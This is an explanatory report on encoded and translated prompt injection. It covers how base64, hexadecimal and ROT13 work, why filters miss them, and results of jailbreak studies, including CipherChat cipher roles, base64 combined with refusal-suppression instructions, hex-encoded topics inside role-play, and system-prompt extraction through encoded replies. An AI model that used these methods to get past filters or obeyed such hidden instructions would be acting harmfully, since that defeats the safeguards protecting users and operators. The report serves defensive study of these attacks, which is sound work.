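# Multilingual and obfuscated prompt injection: what tests on chatbots show, and what is not known about agents that use tools

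## What is an encoded or translated prompt injection?

A prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its user or developer did not give. The attack is possible because the model takes in everything as one sequence of text, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and any web page the user wants summarised. Developers can mark which part is which, but the model follows those marks only because it has learned to, and sometimes it doesn't. Sarsekar and Mirzan's *Prompt Injection* compares the problem with command injection, an older software flaw in which a program passes a user's input to an interpreter, which runs part of it as a command.

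An encoded injection is a prompt injection that the attacker has rewritten using a fixed, reversible rule, such as base64, hexadecimal or ROT13. A translated injection is one in a language other than the one the system mainly works in. In both cases, the attacker hopes that the model will still understand the instruction but that a human reader or a filter (a program or separate model that inspects text before the main model reads it or acts on it) will miss it. Obfuscation means changing the form of an instruction to hide it, and includes much cruder tricks too. Check Point's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, a security vendor's guide, lists deliberate misspellings such as "passwrd" alongside translation and basic encoding.

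The usual definition of prompt injection doesn't require that a person be able to read it. According to *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an injection can be invisible or illegible to humans as long as the model parses it. OWASP is a non-profit whose lists of software risks many companies use as a checklist.

### Injections and jailbreaks

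In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system's own input field. For example, a shop might restrict its assistant to discussing orders, and a customer might write a message that gets it to drop that restriction. In an indirect injection, the attacker places the text in material that the model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a tool result, without interacting with the model directly. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, describes this route in its threat catalogues, under *Indirect*, as a separate data channel, such as a database or website, and notes that the target may be an unwitting user. The trade publication SC Media gives the example of an instruction buried in a product review, which the model follows when the user asks for a summary.

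A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. Security organisations disagree about whether jailbreaking is a kind of prompt injection. According to SC Media, OWASP treats it as a subset, while IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* calls the two distinct techniques that an attacker can combine. Separating the terms is better for interpreting experiments, because the two attacks have different victims and face different obstacles.

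In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and encoding the request may disguise its topic from a model trained to refuse certain topics. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the instruction may be as bland as forwarding an invoice or opening a link, so refusal training is unlikely to stop it. The encoding then disguises the presence of any instruction at all. A user who sends a chatbot an encoded request can also explain how to decode it and what to do with the result. When the encoded string is in the middle of somebody's email, the user doesn't know it is there and so can't give the model that help.

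Most studies that tried encodings on language models tested jailbreaks, so their results bear on prompt injection only by inference. That inference is unreliable whether or not the model decodes the text. A model that answers an encoded request from its user can decode the text, but it might not obey the same text in a document. If a model fails to decode the text in a chat window, it might still do so in a system with a command line, by running one short command.

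### How base64, hexadecimal and ROT13 rewrite a word

Computers store each English letter as a number. In the word "Hello", H is 72, e is 101, l is 108 and o is 111. Hexadecimal and base64 encode those numbers, whereas ROT13 replaces each letter with another.

Hexadecimal writes numbers in base 16, using the digits 0 to 9 and then the letters a to f for 10 to 15. The code for H is 72, which is four sixteens plus eight, so H becomes 48. The code for e is 101, which is six sixteens plus five, so e becomes 65. The codes for l and o are 108 and 111, which become 6c and 6f. The word "Hello" therefore becomes 48656c6c6f.

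Base64 regroups the binary digits (bits) of a text. Each stored letter takes up eight bits, so three letters make 24, which base64 splits into four groups of six. Six bits can represent any number from 0 to 63, and base64 assigns each number a printable character: A to Z for 0 to 25, a to z for 26 to 51, then the digits 0 to 9 and two symbols. The first three letters of "Hello" are 01001000 01100101 01101100 in binary. Split into groups of six, they become 010010 000110 010101 101100, or 18, 6, 21 and 44, which base64 writes as S, G, V and s. The remaining "lo" has only 16 bits, so base64 adds two zeros to complete a third group, which gives b, G and 8, and puts an equals sign in the empty fourth place. The result is SGVsbG8=.

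ROT13 replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, so "Hello" becomes "Uryyb". Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying ROT13 again restores the original.

| Encoding | "Hello" becomes | Growth in length for long English text | Spaces between words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | SGVsbG8= | about 4/3 | disappear into the code |
| Hexadecimal | 48656c6c6f | 2 | become the pair 20 |
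| ROT13 | Uryyb | 1 (no growth) | stay where they were |

Padding makes base64 lengthen a short word proportionally more than a long text, so "Hello" grows from five characters to eight. The ratios apply only to text in which each character takes up one byte (eight binary digits), as unaccented English letters do. In UTF-8, the standard way of storing text on the web, the Chinese greeting 你好 takes up six bytes, and base64 turns its two characters into eight, 5L2g5aW9. An attacker can therefore translate an instruction and then encode it in base64. ROT13 leaves Chinese unchanged because it replaces only the 26 letters of the basic Latin alphabet.

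None of the three encodings uses a secret key, so unlike encryption, they hide a message only from a reader who doesn't recognise the format or doesn't bother to decode it. Base64 exists to carry images and attachments through channels that accept only text, and any programming language can decode it in a line or two. Language models can often decode it too, because their training data includes a great deal of it from the web.

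The encodings do defeat a search for the original words. A filter that scans for "Hello" won't find it in any of the three outputs. Adding SGVsbG8= to the list of forbidden strings wouldn't reliably catch the base64 version, because base64 works in groups of three bytes and the output depends on where in the group a word begins. With one space before it, "Hello" becomes IEhlbGxv. Banning anything that looks like base64 would also block the attachments.

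Translation works differently from encoding, although security guides tend to group the two. No fixed rule turns "Hello" into "Bonjour" (it could also be "Salut"), and no rule turns it back with certainty. The output is ordinary language that any French speaker can read. Translation hides an instruction from people who don't know the language and from filters built or tuned mainly on English. A decoder doesn't help, so the filter has to be able to handle the language.

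### Where the category comes from

The practice of grouping multilingual and encoded attacks together comes largely from OWASP. Its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, published in November 2024, puts prompt injection first. One example scenario in that entry, "Multilingual/Obfuscated Attack", describes an attacker who uses several languages, or encodes instructions in base64 or emojis, to evade filters and steer the model. OWASP gives no success rate for this example.

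MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a continually updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems, puts encoded and visually hidden prompts under one technique, "LLM Prompt Obfuscation" (AML.T0068), which dates from March 2025. Most of the description covers visual concealment: tiny text, text in the colour of the background, hidden parts of a web page, and instructions in an image's pixels or a file's metadata. The description ends with encodings and names base64 and ROT13 as examples. MITRE says an attacker might use encodings because they may get past automatic guardrails and because a person supervising the system may not recognise the text as malicious.

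The entry doesn't mention hexadecimal, but "an encoding scheme" plainly covers it. It doesn't mention translation either. MITRE lists that under a different ATLAS technique, AML.T0054, "LLM Jailbreak", along with encoding and euphemism, as a way to disguise a forbidden request. ATLAS therefore leans the same way as the research, since it explicitly mentions translation in connection with users who want prohibited content, not strangers who plant instructions in a document. MITRE also grades techniques by maturity. It labels jailbreaks "Realized", meaning that attackers have used them in real incidents, and gives prompt obfuscation the lower label "Demonstrated". That grade covers the whole technique, including white text on a white background, so it is not a finding about base64 in particular.

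OWASP has since revised its list, in an edition dated 3 August 2026. Neither its description of the edition nor its press release of 2 September names any attack scenarios (OWASP, 2026), so it is unclear from them whether the multilingual scenario was kept. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a vendor's paraphrase of the new entry, keeps the point that an injection need not be human-readable. However, it highlights invisible Unicode characters, which hide text by a different method from any of the encodings above. For now, the 2025 entry is the one to cite for the multilingual scenario.

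Prompt injection still ranks first on OWASP's list of LLM risks, but the ranking is weak evidence of how often it happens. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP examined 7,714 incidents for this edition, the first time it had used such a collection, but still based the ranking mainly on a community vote. The vote and the incident data did not always agree, including on prompt injection, as the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* indicates. Even an accurate count of all prompt injections would not show what share were encoded or translated.

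### From answers to actions

A plain chatbot only writes answers, so the damage from a successful injection lies in what it writes, and someone still has to read the answer and act on it. A tool-using agent is a model that can call functions, such as search, email or a command line, and read their results. It works in a loop in which the model writes a function call, the surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model decides on the next call. Each result can contain text written by an outsider.

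MITRE's technique AML.T0078 covers an agent that retrieves a web page for a user and encounters an injection there. AML.T0053 covers how an attacker with influence over an agent can then use it to call connected applications, retrieve private data or execute code. Some of these tools may be ones the user could not have reached directly. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, argued in OWASP's September announcement that developers should assume a model will sometimes be fooled and put enforceable controls around what it can access and do.

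An encoded injection against an agent has to meet conditions that a chat test doesn't impose. The string has to reach the model intact, as part of a web page or email that the software may have shortened or cleaned. The model then has to decode it without being asked, treat the decoded text as an instruction, set aside or interrupt the user's task, and produce a valid function call with the right details. A failure at any of these points ends the attack. But the attack doesn't have to persuade a human of anything, and an agent with a command line can use that to decode the string reliably.

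Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that meet a study's own definition of success. In a hypothetical example, an experimenter plants 100 encoded instructions. The model correctly decodes 60, says it will comply with 20, and carries out 5. The attack success rate is 60, 20 or 5 per cent, depending on which of these the study counts as success. Percentages from two studies are comparable only if both counted the same event.

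A decoding check helps to interpret a low attack success rate. The experimenter gives the model harmless text in the same encoding and asks what it says. If the model can't read ROT13, its failure to obey a ROT13 injection is no evidence that it resists injections, and a later model that can read the injection may obey it.

Defences complicate the count further. Testing a filter by itself, on a file of malicious and innocent strings, gives its detection rate. Testing a defence in the loop, while the agent works, measures the agent and defence together, including cases where the filter misses a string that the model would have ignored anyway. Such a test also has to report benign utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, with or without the defence. Otherwise, a defence that deleted every tool result would score best because no injection would succeed, even though the agent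 would be useless for any task that depends on what its tools return.

AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, places injections in the results that an agent's tools return. It measures whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's. However, its stock attack texts are in plain English.

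## Why can a model follow text that a filter cannot read?

In pretraining, a language model learns to read by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. Safety training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests, but uses a smaller and less varied set of examples. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls one result of this imbalance mismatched generalization. It occurs when a prompt is in a form that the model can read and follow but that safety training didn't cover. The model then answers as if it had never had safety training.

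Wei and colleagues' clearest example is base64. They argue that large models see enough of it in pretraining to follow instructions written in it, whereas safety training probably includes nothing so unnatural. They had only indirect evidence for this, because the companies didn't disclose how they trained their models. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't follow base64 instructions, while the more capable GPT-4 could, and did so with fewer safeguards. Wei and colleagues didn't expect larger models to solve the problem, since safety training would have to cover each new form of text a model learns to read. They guessed that GPT-5 might be able to follow instructions in ROT13, which GPT-4 couldn't do reliably.

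This account is about jailbreaks and needs adjusting for prompt injection, because refusal training does little to stop an injection. Training the model to treat text in a document or tool result as material to work on, rather than as instructions, might stop one. If developers did that training mostly in plain English, a model might obey a base64 instruction that it would have ignored in English. Wei and colleagues didn't test this, and a model might instead be less likely to obey the base64 version. A block of base64 in an email is usually an attachment, and the model may have learned to ignore those.

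A filter that is itself a language model can also fail to read text that the main model can follow, and the gap is often wider. The filter has to check every message, so operators have a reason to choose a small, cheap model, and small models can generally read fewer encodings. Wei and colleagues point out that a filter can't flag a base64 attack if it can't decode base64. They argue for "safety-capability parity", where safety mechanisms are as sophisticated as the model they protect.

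However, a filter can also read an attack and still let it through. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish this failure from a failure to read by searching the internal activity of two open filter models for traces of the harmful content. The distinction matters because more training on which prompts to block might help a filter that read the content and passed it, but not one that never read it. For base64, hexadecimal and ROT13, which both filters almost never blocked, the method couldn't establish which failure had occurred. Inability to read is at least a plausible cause for some encodings. Of the 19 tested, Llama-3.1-8B, the model underlying one filter, couldn't decode 12 at all, and Mistral-7B, the model underlying the other, couldn't decode 14.

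*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that if a filter runs much faster than the model, there can be harmful prompts that the filter can't tell from ordinary ones. The proof assumes the security of a cryptographic time-lock puzzle, which nobody can solve without a set amount of computing time, and it constructs a model to go with the prompts. Any computer can decode Base64 almost instantly, though, so when a filter misses it, the cause is a missing decoder or inadequate training, not a lack of computing time.

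### How languages differ from encodings

Wei and colleagues list translation as another way to exploit mismatched generalization. Developers had claimed that safety training carried over between languages, but the success of base64 made Wei and colleagues cautious about how far it would. The worry is greatest for languages with little training data, such as Zulu. A model may have been trained on enough Zulu to follow a request, but on too few Zulu refusals to decline it.

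Scarce data affects languages and encodings differently, though. A model that has fully learned the rule for base64 can read any sentence in base64 that it could read in plain text. For Zulu, it has to learn the vocabulary and grammar from examples, and where those are scarce it will miss or misread words. A rarer language is less likely to appear in safety training, but the model is also less likely to understand an instruction written in it. The best language for an attacker may therefore be one that the model reads fairly well but saw little of in safety training, which needn't be the rarest.

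Encoded text and text in a language like Zulu also need different remedies. A decoder can turn base64 back into plain text for the filter to read. The nearest equivalent for Zulu is a machine translation system, which is also a trained model and may be weak in the same languages as the filter.

Once a model can read an encoded message, it may treat it much like a message in a foreign language. A chatbot that gets a question in French usually answers it, and translates it only if the user asks. Hartmann (2024), in *LLMs Understand Base64*, suggests that base64 works similarly because instruction training teaches models to follow requests by default, whatever form they arrive in. He was discussing messages from users, and the default may not extend to a string inside someone else's document.

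### Why some encodings are easier to decode than others

A model's skill with an encoding depends heavily on how often that encoding appeared in its pretraining data. Hartmann thinks models learn to decode base64 because doing so helps them predict the text of web pages that contain it. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on harmless encrypted text and concluded that models decrypt only the forms of encryption that occur in their pretraining data.

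ROT13 shows the effect of familiarity. It is a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is no harder in principle than a shift of 12, but internet users have long used ROT13 to hide spoilers, so it appears much more often in training data. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a test set whose designers graded ROT13 as easy, other shifts as medium, and arbitrary letter substitutions the model had never seen as hard. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), the open model Qwen2.5-32B didn't get a single text exactly right with a shift of 12.

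Models may have some ability to work out an unfamiliar code from examples. In *ICL CIPHERS* (2025), six models did slightly better on tasks disguised with a reversible substitution than on tasks disguised with an irreversible one. The gap appeared in all four datasets.

Decoding is also harder because models don't receive text letter by letter. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are often whole words or large parts of words, and gives the model a number for each. Encodings work on letters or bytes, so a model can apply the rule only if it has learned how each token is spelled. ROT13 turns common words into rare strings, which tend to split into short, unfamiliar pieces. Base64 is harder to decode in pieces than hexadecimal, because two of every four characters combine bits from neighbouring letters.

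A cipher with a simple rule can still be hard for a model if it produces many tokens. Bacon's cipher, which writes each letter as a run of five As and Bs, multiplied the token count by 7.93, and the models in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* struggled with it. The cipher is also rare in training data, so it's hard to say how much of the trouble came from the extra tokens. Researchers disagree about whether splitting text into tokens is always a handicap. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites an earlier study in which models solved 77 per cent of simple ciphers, and attributes part of that success to the way the text was split.

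### How accurately models decode

The most detailed figures for base64 come from *Base64Bench*, a benchmark posted in October 2025 as a short side project. It tested how well models could encode and decode 1,700 strings of 34 types, from common words to secret keys, without tools or written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9 per cent of the answers exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 73.7 per cent, and GPT-5, on its minimal reasoning setting, got 65.8 per cent. The benchmark left out three other Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5, because they refused the task or set off safety filters too often. Its author suspected they would have done best.

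These scores probably understate how well the same models would read an injection. They combine encoding and decoding, and most of the models were better at decoding, which is all an injection requires. The test also included many random strings, where a model can't use context to guess the next word. Most models decoded common words, error messages and web addresses far more easily. Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly decoded 58 per cent of random strings of about 130 characters, and was the only model to decode any random strings of about 800 characters or more.

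Long strings are harder to decode because small errors accumulate. Suppose that a model decodes each group of four base64 characters correctly 99 per cent of the time (an invented figure) and that errors are independent. It would decode a string of 40 groups perfectly about 67 per cent of the time, and a string of 400 groups about 2 per cent of the time.

An injection doesn't always need perfect decoding, because a sentence with one wrong letter still makes sense. When *Base64Bench* accepted answers that were at least 95 per cent similar to the correct one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose to 91.6 per cent, which means that many of its wrong answers were nearly right. Small errors matter more in an account number, where one wrong digit will stop a payment from reaching the attacker. Models can also get rare words wrong. A reader of *Base64Bench* gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a long, damaged base64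 text, and the model recovered most of it but turned "Ctenidae", a family of spiders, into "candidate".

Larger models generally did better. In *Base64Bench*, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) was almost useless at base64, and the ability to use it began to appear at around 17 billion. But these results date quickly. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash literal encoded strings and the encoding rule. The models recovered 86 or 87 of 87 messages in base64 and 53 to 55 of 56 in hexadecimal.

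Recent evidence on ROT13 is more limited. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) sent several chatbots a harmless ROT13 message asking them to call him by a particular name if they understood it. He reports that even the fast versions, which don't reason at length before answering, could read it. He tested only one short message, so the results can't give an error rate. Claude Opus 4.6 didn't answer because its safety filter paused the chat. An encoded message can therefore set off a filter even when its content is harmless.

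Older models were much worse at shift ciphers. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts when it answered directly and averaged 32 per cent when it wrote out its steps. This helps explain why models trained to reason at length did much better than ordinary chat models in *CipherBank* (2025), although the reasoning models still had trouble with classical ciphers.

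Many decoding tests give the model help that an injection might not. In *Embers of Autoregression*, for example, McCoy and colleagues (2023) explained ROT13 in the prompt and showed the model a solved example before asking it to decode another sentence. High accuracy on such a test doesn't show how often a model will recognise and decode an unlabelled string in an email.

Tools can remove most of the remaining difficulty. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark in which models analyse malicious scripts, gives agents exact decoders for base64, hexadecimal and ROT13, along with instructions not to guess. If an agent passes the whole string to the right decoder, the length of the string and the size of the model need not limit accuracy. But the agents in that benchmark also have instructions to decode what they find, and an agent summarising someone's inbox normally doesn't.

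### The four steps to a completed action

The conditions that an encoded injection has to meet against an agent come down to four steps: reaching the model (R), decoding (D), being taken as an instruction (I) and a completed action (A). The chance of success is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

P(success) = P(R) × P(D | R) × P(I | R, D) × P(A | R, D, I)

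The vertical bar means "given", so P(D | R) is the share of strings that the model decodes among those that reach it. For plain text in a language the model knows well, this share is close to 1.

A filter changes the chance that an injection reaches the model, and the model's skill with an encoding changes the chance that it decodes the text. Mismatched generalization, applied to injections, is a claim about the chance that the model obeys an instruction once it has decoded it. If training to ignore instructions in documents covers encoded text poorly, the model should obey a larger share of the encoded instructions it decodes than of the plain ones it reads. Encoded injections could still succeed less often overall, because the model fails to decode some of them.

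Counting only the final outcome or only refusals hides these differences. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tested four small models on two encodings. The models recovered none of the text but refused nearly all the prompts, including harmless ones. A researcher who counted only refusals of harmful prompts would have concluded that the models were very safe.

The following example uses invented numbers and treats the last step as certain. Without a filter, every injection reaches the model. The model reads all the plain-text injections and follows 10 per cent of them. It decodes 60 per cent of the encoded ones and follows 3 per cent of those it decodes. The operator then adds a filter that lets through 20 per cent of plain-text injections and 80 per cent of encoded ones. A later version of the model decodes 95 per cent of encoded injections but still follows 3 per cent of those it decodes.

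| Invented case | Plain text succeeds | Encoded text succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.0 × 0.10 = 10% | 0.6 × 0.03 = 1.8% |
| Filter | 0.2 × 1.0 × 0.10 = 2.0% | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.03 = 1.44% |
| Filter and better decoding | 0.2 × 1.0 × 0.10 = 2.0% | 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.03 = 2.28% |

A ranking of attacks measured without a defence may not hold with one. Without the filter, plain text succeeds more than five times as often as encoded text. The filter nearly closes this gap because it blocks far more plain text than encoded text, and encoded text moves ahead once the model can decode more than about 83 per cent of it. A test of the new model without the filter would still show plain text well ahead, with a success rate of 10 per cent against 2.85 per cent for encoded text.

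A better filter can also make encoded text succeed more often than plain text. If the original model stayed the same and the filter let through only 10 per cent of plain text, plain text would succeed 1 per cent of the time and encoded text still 1.44 per cent. The filter would still be worth having, because without it the better attack, plain text, would succeed 10 per cent of the time.

Real rates are harder to combine, because the filter and the model may be able to read the same strings. Suppose the original model can decode 60 of 100 encoded strings, and the filter blocks 20 of those 60. The model can then decode only 40 of the 80 strings that reach it, or 50 per cent, and the success rate falls from 1.44 to 1.2 per cent. Multiplying a filter's pass rate from one study by a model's decoding rate from another would miss this overlap, so researchers have to measure decoding on the strings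 that the filter lets through.

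## What happened when base64, hex and ROT13 were tried on chatbots?

In most experiments with these encodings, a researcher takes harmful requests that a chatbot normally refuses, encodes them, sends them as ordinary user messages and counts how often the chatbot answers. Under this report's definitions, these are jailbreak tests, even when their titles mention injection. Their success rates range from zero to 94 per cent. Much of that variation comes from what other text the researcher sent with the encoded request and which replies counted as a success.

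### Separating the encoding from the text around it

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 in April and May 2023. They used 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's safety testing, so the developers had already worked on refusing requests like these. The researchers read every reply and labelled it a refusal, a harmful answer on the topic, or unclear, which covered replies that misunderstood the request. They didn't grade the harmful answers for accuracy.

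In their main base64 attack, they encoded the request, told the model that it was in base64, and asked for the answer in base64 too. Three variants each left out at least one of these steps. The table gives the number of harmful answers out of 32, calculated from the published fractions.

| What the user sent | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Base64 request, answer wanted in base64 | 11 | 12 | 1 |
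| Base64 request, no demand for a base64 answer | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain request, answer wanted in base64 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Base64 request with no other text | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| ROT13 request | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The full attack clearly worked on the two stronger models. Wei and colleagues concluded that encoding the input mattered more than encoding the output, and that doing both was by far the most effective. The table supports the second claim well, but the first depends on a difference of one request on GPT-4, and the difference is reversed on Claude.

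Asking for an encoded reply may help an attack because each part of a model's reply depends on what it has already written. Wei and colleagues think the opening of a reply makes the model more or less likely to refuse. Refusals tend to open with stock phrases, and base64 text looks nothing like them.

The weaker variants, which encoded only the input, are the relevant ones for prompt injection, because someone who hides an instruction in an email usually wants the agent to act and has little use for a reply in base64. In these variants, GPT-4's harmful answers rose from one to three or five, depending on the variant, and Claude's from zero to at most one. With 32 requests, chance could explain differences that small.

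Base64 did much better when combined with other tricks. Wei and colleagues paired it with two instructions, one to begin the reply with an agreeable phrase and one to avoid the usual vocabulary of a refusal. The first instruction alone got harmful answers to 22 per cent of requests from GPT-4 and 0 per cent from Claude. The second alone got them for 25 per cent and 16 per cent. Both instructions together with base64 reached 56 per cent on GPT-4 and 66 per cent on Claude. A version with further demands about style and format reached 94 and 81 per cent, and did about as well on 317 requests the researchers hadn't seen while designing it. But every combination included base64, so the experiment can't show how much the encoding contributed to these totals.

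ROT13 mostly caused confusion. GPT-4 gave 20 unclear replies out of 32, and Claude gave 29. Of the 12 requests that GPT-4 either answered or refused, it answered 5, a larger share than for the main base64 attack. The sample is small, but it suggests that GPT-4's low ROT13 score came more from misreading requests than from refusing them.

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, gave the model much more help. Their method, CipherChat, began with a standing instruction that told the model it was an expert in a cipher, explained how the cipher worked, and told it to converse in the cipher without translating. They then gave it three examples of harmful questions with harmful answers, all in the cipher. When they sent a new question in the cipher, the model answered in the cipher, and a program decoded the answer.

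The researchers tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 11 kinds of unsafe question, with 199 questions of each kind, in Chinese and English. They used GPT-4 to classify the replies as safe or unsafe. People who checked its classifications for the crime questions found them 96.3 per cent accurate on average.

CipherChat tested encodings similar to ROT13 and hexadecimal, but it didn't test either of those or base64. It used a Caesar cipher with a shift of 3, where ROT13 uses 13, and ASCII, which writes each character as its code number, much as hexadecimal does. GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 73.4 per cent of the English crime questions in the Caesar cipher and 68.3 per cent in ASCII, but to none of the same questions in plain English with nothing added.

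That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the cipher from the effect of the rest of the prompt. Yuan and colleagues also tested a version called SelfCipher, in which they told the model that it was conversing in a cipher but left every word in ordinary language. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's replies to the English crime questions that were unsafe with SelfCipher and with the real ciphers.

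| Text around the question | Plain English | Caesar | Morse | ASCII |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples only | 1.0 | 52.8 | 60.8 | 57.8 |
| Cipher-expert role and harmful examples | 70.9 | 73.4 | 55.3 | 68.3 |
| Cipher-expert role and harmless examples | 1.0 | 25.6 | 39.7 | 2.0 |
| Cipher-expert role, no examples | 3.0 | no usable replies | no usable replies | 6.5 |

Within each row, the supporting text has the same role and the encoding changes. In the top row, putting the examples and the question into a cipher raised the rate of unsafe replies from 1 per cent to more than half. The third row is better evidence because its prompts contain no harmful examples, which might themselves have encouraged unsafe replies. The Caesar cipher still raised the rate in that row from 1 to 25.6 per cent, although ASCII made almost no difference. An encoding can therefore change a chatbot's answer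 by itself, at least in a model of that period that had been shown how to use the encoding.

In the second row, once the role and the harmful examples had got past GPT-4's refusals, plain English did about as well as the ciphers. The role seems to have worked because it mentioned a cipher. When Yuan and colleagues replaced "Cipher Code" with "English" in the SelfCipher instruction, the rate fell from 70.9 to 1.0 per cent. They suggest that telling a model to use something other than natural language takes it outside its safety training, even if nothing is actually encoded.

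A model can read a code without complying with harmful requests written in it. In a smaller test, Anthropic's Claude 2 gave sensible replies to 96 per cent of the ASCII questions, and none of those replies was unsafe. The Llama 2 and Falcon models in the same test gave few or no usable replies in ASCII and none in the Caesar cipher.

The best-known success rate for hexadecimal comes from *Assessing Vulnerabilities in State-of-the-Art Large Language Models Through Hex Injection* (Gu and Liu, 2025), a two-page student abstract. It reports 94 per cent for Llama 3 and 3.1 and 86 per cent for Gemma 2, but its detailed results show that the 94 per cent applies to only one model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

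The attack put only the harmful topic into hexadecimal, with plain English text before and after it to set up a role-play. Gu and Liu took 50 harmful prompts from a public collection and reviewed the replies by hand for content that someone could act on. They also ran the same role-play with the topic in plain English, so the effect of the hexadecimal can be measured separately.

| Model | Role-play, topic in plain English | Role-play, topic in hexadecimal |
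|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 of 50 (2%) | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 of 50 (6%) | 42 of 50 (84%) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37 of 50 (74%) | 43 of 50 (86%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 of 150 (0%) | 25 of 150 (17%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 0 of 200 (0%) |

Adding hexadecimal to the role-play raised the success rate by 92 and 78 percentage points on the two large Llama models. On Gemma 2, the role-play alone had already produced most of the successes, and the six extra successes with hexadecimal could be chance. Gu and Liu never sent hexadecimal without the role-play, so 94 per cent isn't a success rate for hexadecimal alone. The encoding might work only when a story prompts the model to decode the topic and write about it.

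The small models often failed to decode the topic, so they had nothing harmful to answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from base64 for the same reason in 2023. The researchers had expected the small models to be the easiest to fool.

### What counts as a success

In *Experimental Evaluation of Non-Natural Language Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs*, Nguyen, Kumar and colleagues encoded ten requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions, and sent them to 14 models between April and June 2025. They sorted the replies by hand into harmful, unrelated, unclear and two kinds of refusal. The attack success rate averaged 46 per cent for base64, but it counted every reply except a refusal, including the nonsense that a model produces when it can't read the encoding.

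The success rate depends heavily on whether unrelated replies count as successes. The paper reports that Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B couldn't understand base64 and gave unrelated replies. If they did so for all ten requests, these three models supplied 30 of the roughly 64 successes in the 140 base64 tests. Counting those 30 as failures would cut the success rate to about 24 per cent, and some of the remaining successes were also unclear or unrelated.

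The distortion is greater in the 2023 results. By Wei and colleagues' definition of success, their main base64 attack succeeded on 3 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 34 per cent of requests to GPT-4. If unclear replies counted as successes, the figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo would rise to 94 per cent, while GPT-4 would stay at 34. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which couldn't read the attack, would then look nearly three times as vulnerable as GPT-4, which answered it.

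The descriptions of individual models are therefore more useful than the average. In mid-2025 tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the models could all read base64 but responded to the requests very differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash decoded the requests and declined them with a warning. OpenAI's o3-mini refused outright, while o4-mini sometimes failed to decode the text and wrote something harmless on another subject. GPT-4.1 and ChatGPT-4o gave harmful answers to some requests, and Grok 3 complied with most of them.

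Even these results don't show the effect of the encoding alone, because Nguyen and colleagues report no matching test of the ten requests in plain English. They also reached some models through programming interfaces and others through free chat websites. A website can add its own hidden instructions and filters, so some of the differences may come from the service rather than the model.

A looser criterion can also inflate results for models that read encoded text fairly well. Gu and Liu mention that the larger models sometimes decoded a topic wrongly and continued anyway, and that this rarely made the attack fail. They don't give a rule for telling a harmful answer to the intended question from a harmful answer to a different one.

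### Asking for the reply in code

Encoding can also disguise a model's output. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, asked chatbots to reveal their system instructions, which a developer gives a model before any user interacts with it. These can contain internal policies and sometimes, unwisely, passwords or access keys. The requests were in ordinary English, and only the answers were meant to be in base64, ROT13 or another format.

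The procedure deals with two of the problems above. Before attacking a model, the researchers sent it harmless requests to find out which formats it could produce, and used only those. They also asked each model directly for the protected information. Of the 80 system instructions they had written for settings such as finance and healthcare, they kept the 46 that every model refused to disclose. They then asked for these instructions in each format. A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether a reply leaked anything, including fragments, paraphrases and encoded text.

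They also tested a way to harden the instructions. Before deployment, GPT-OSS-120B rewrote each instruction to forbid partial as well as full disclosure, to require a refusal when a request would expose the secret, and to put confidentiality above anything the user asked for. The rewritten text didn't mention particular encodings. The table gives the percentage of instructions that leaked before and after the rewrite for three of the 13 formats. YAML is a readable plain-text format for settings files.

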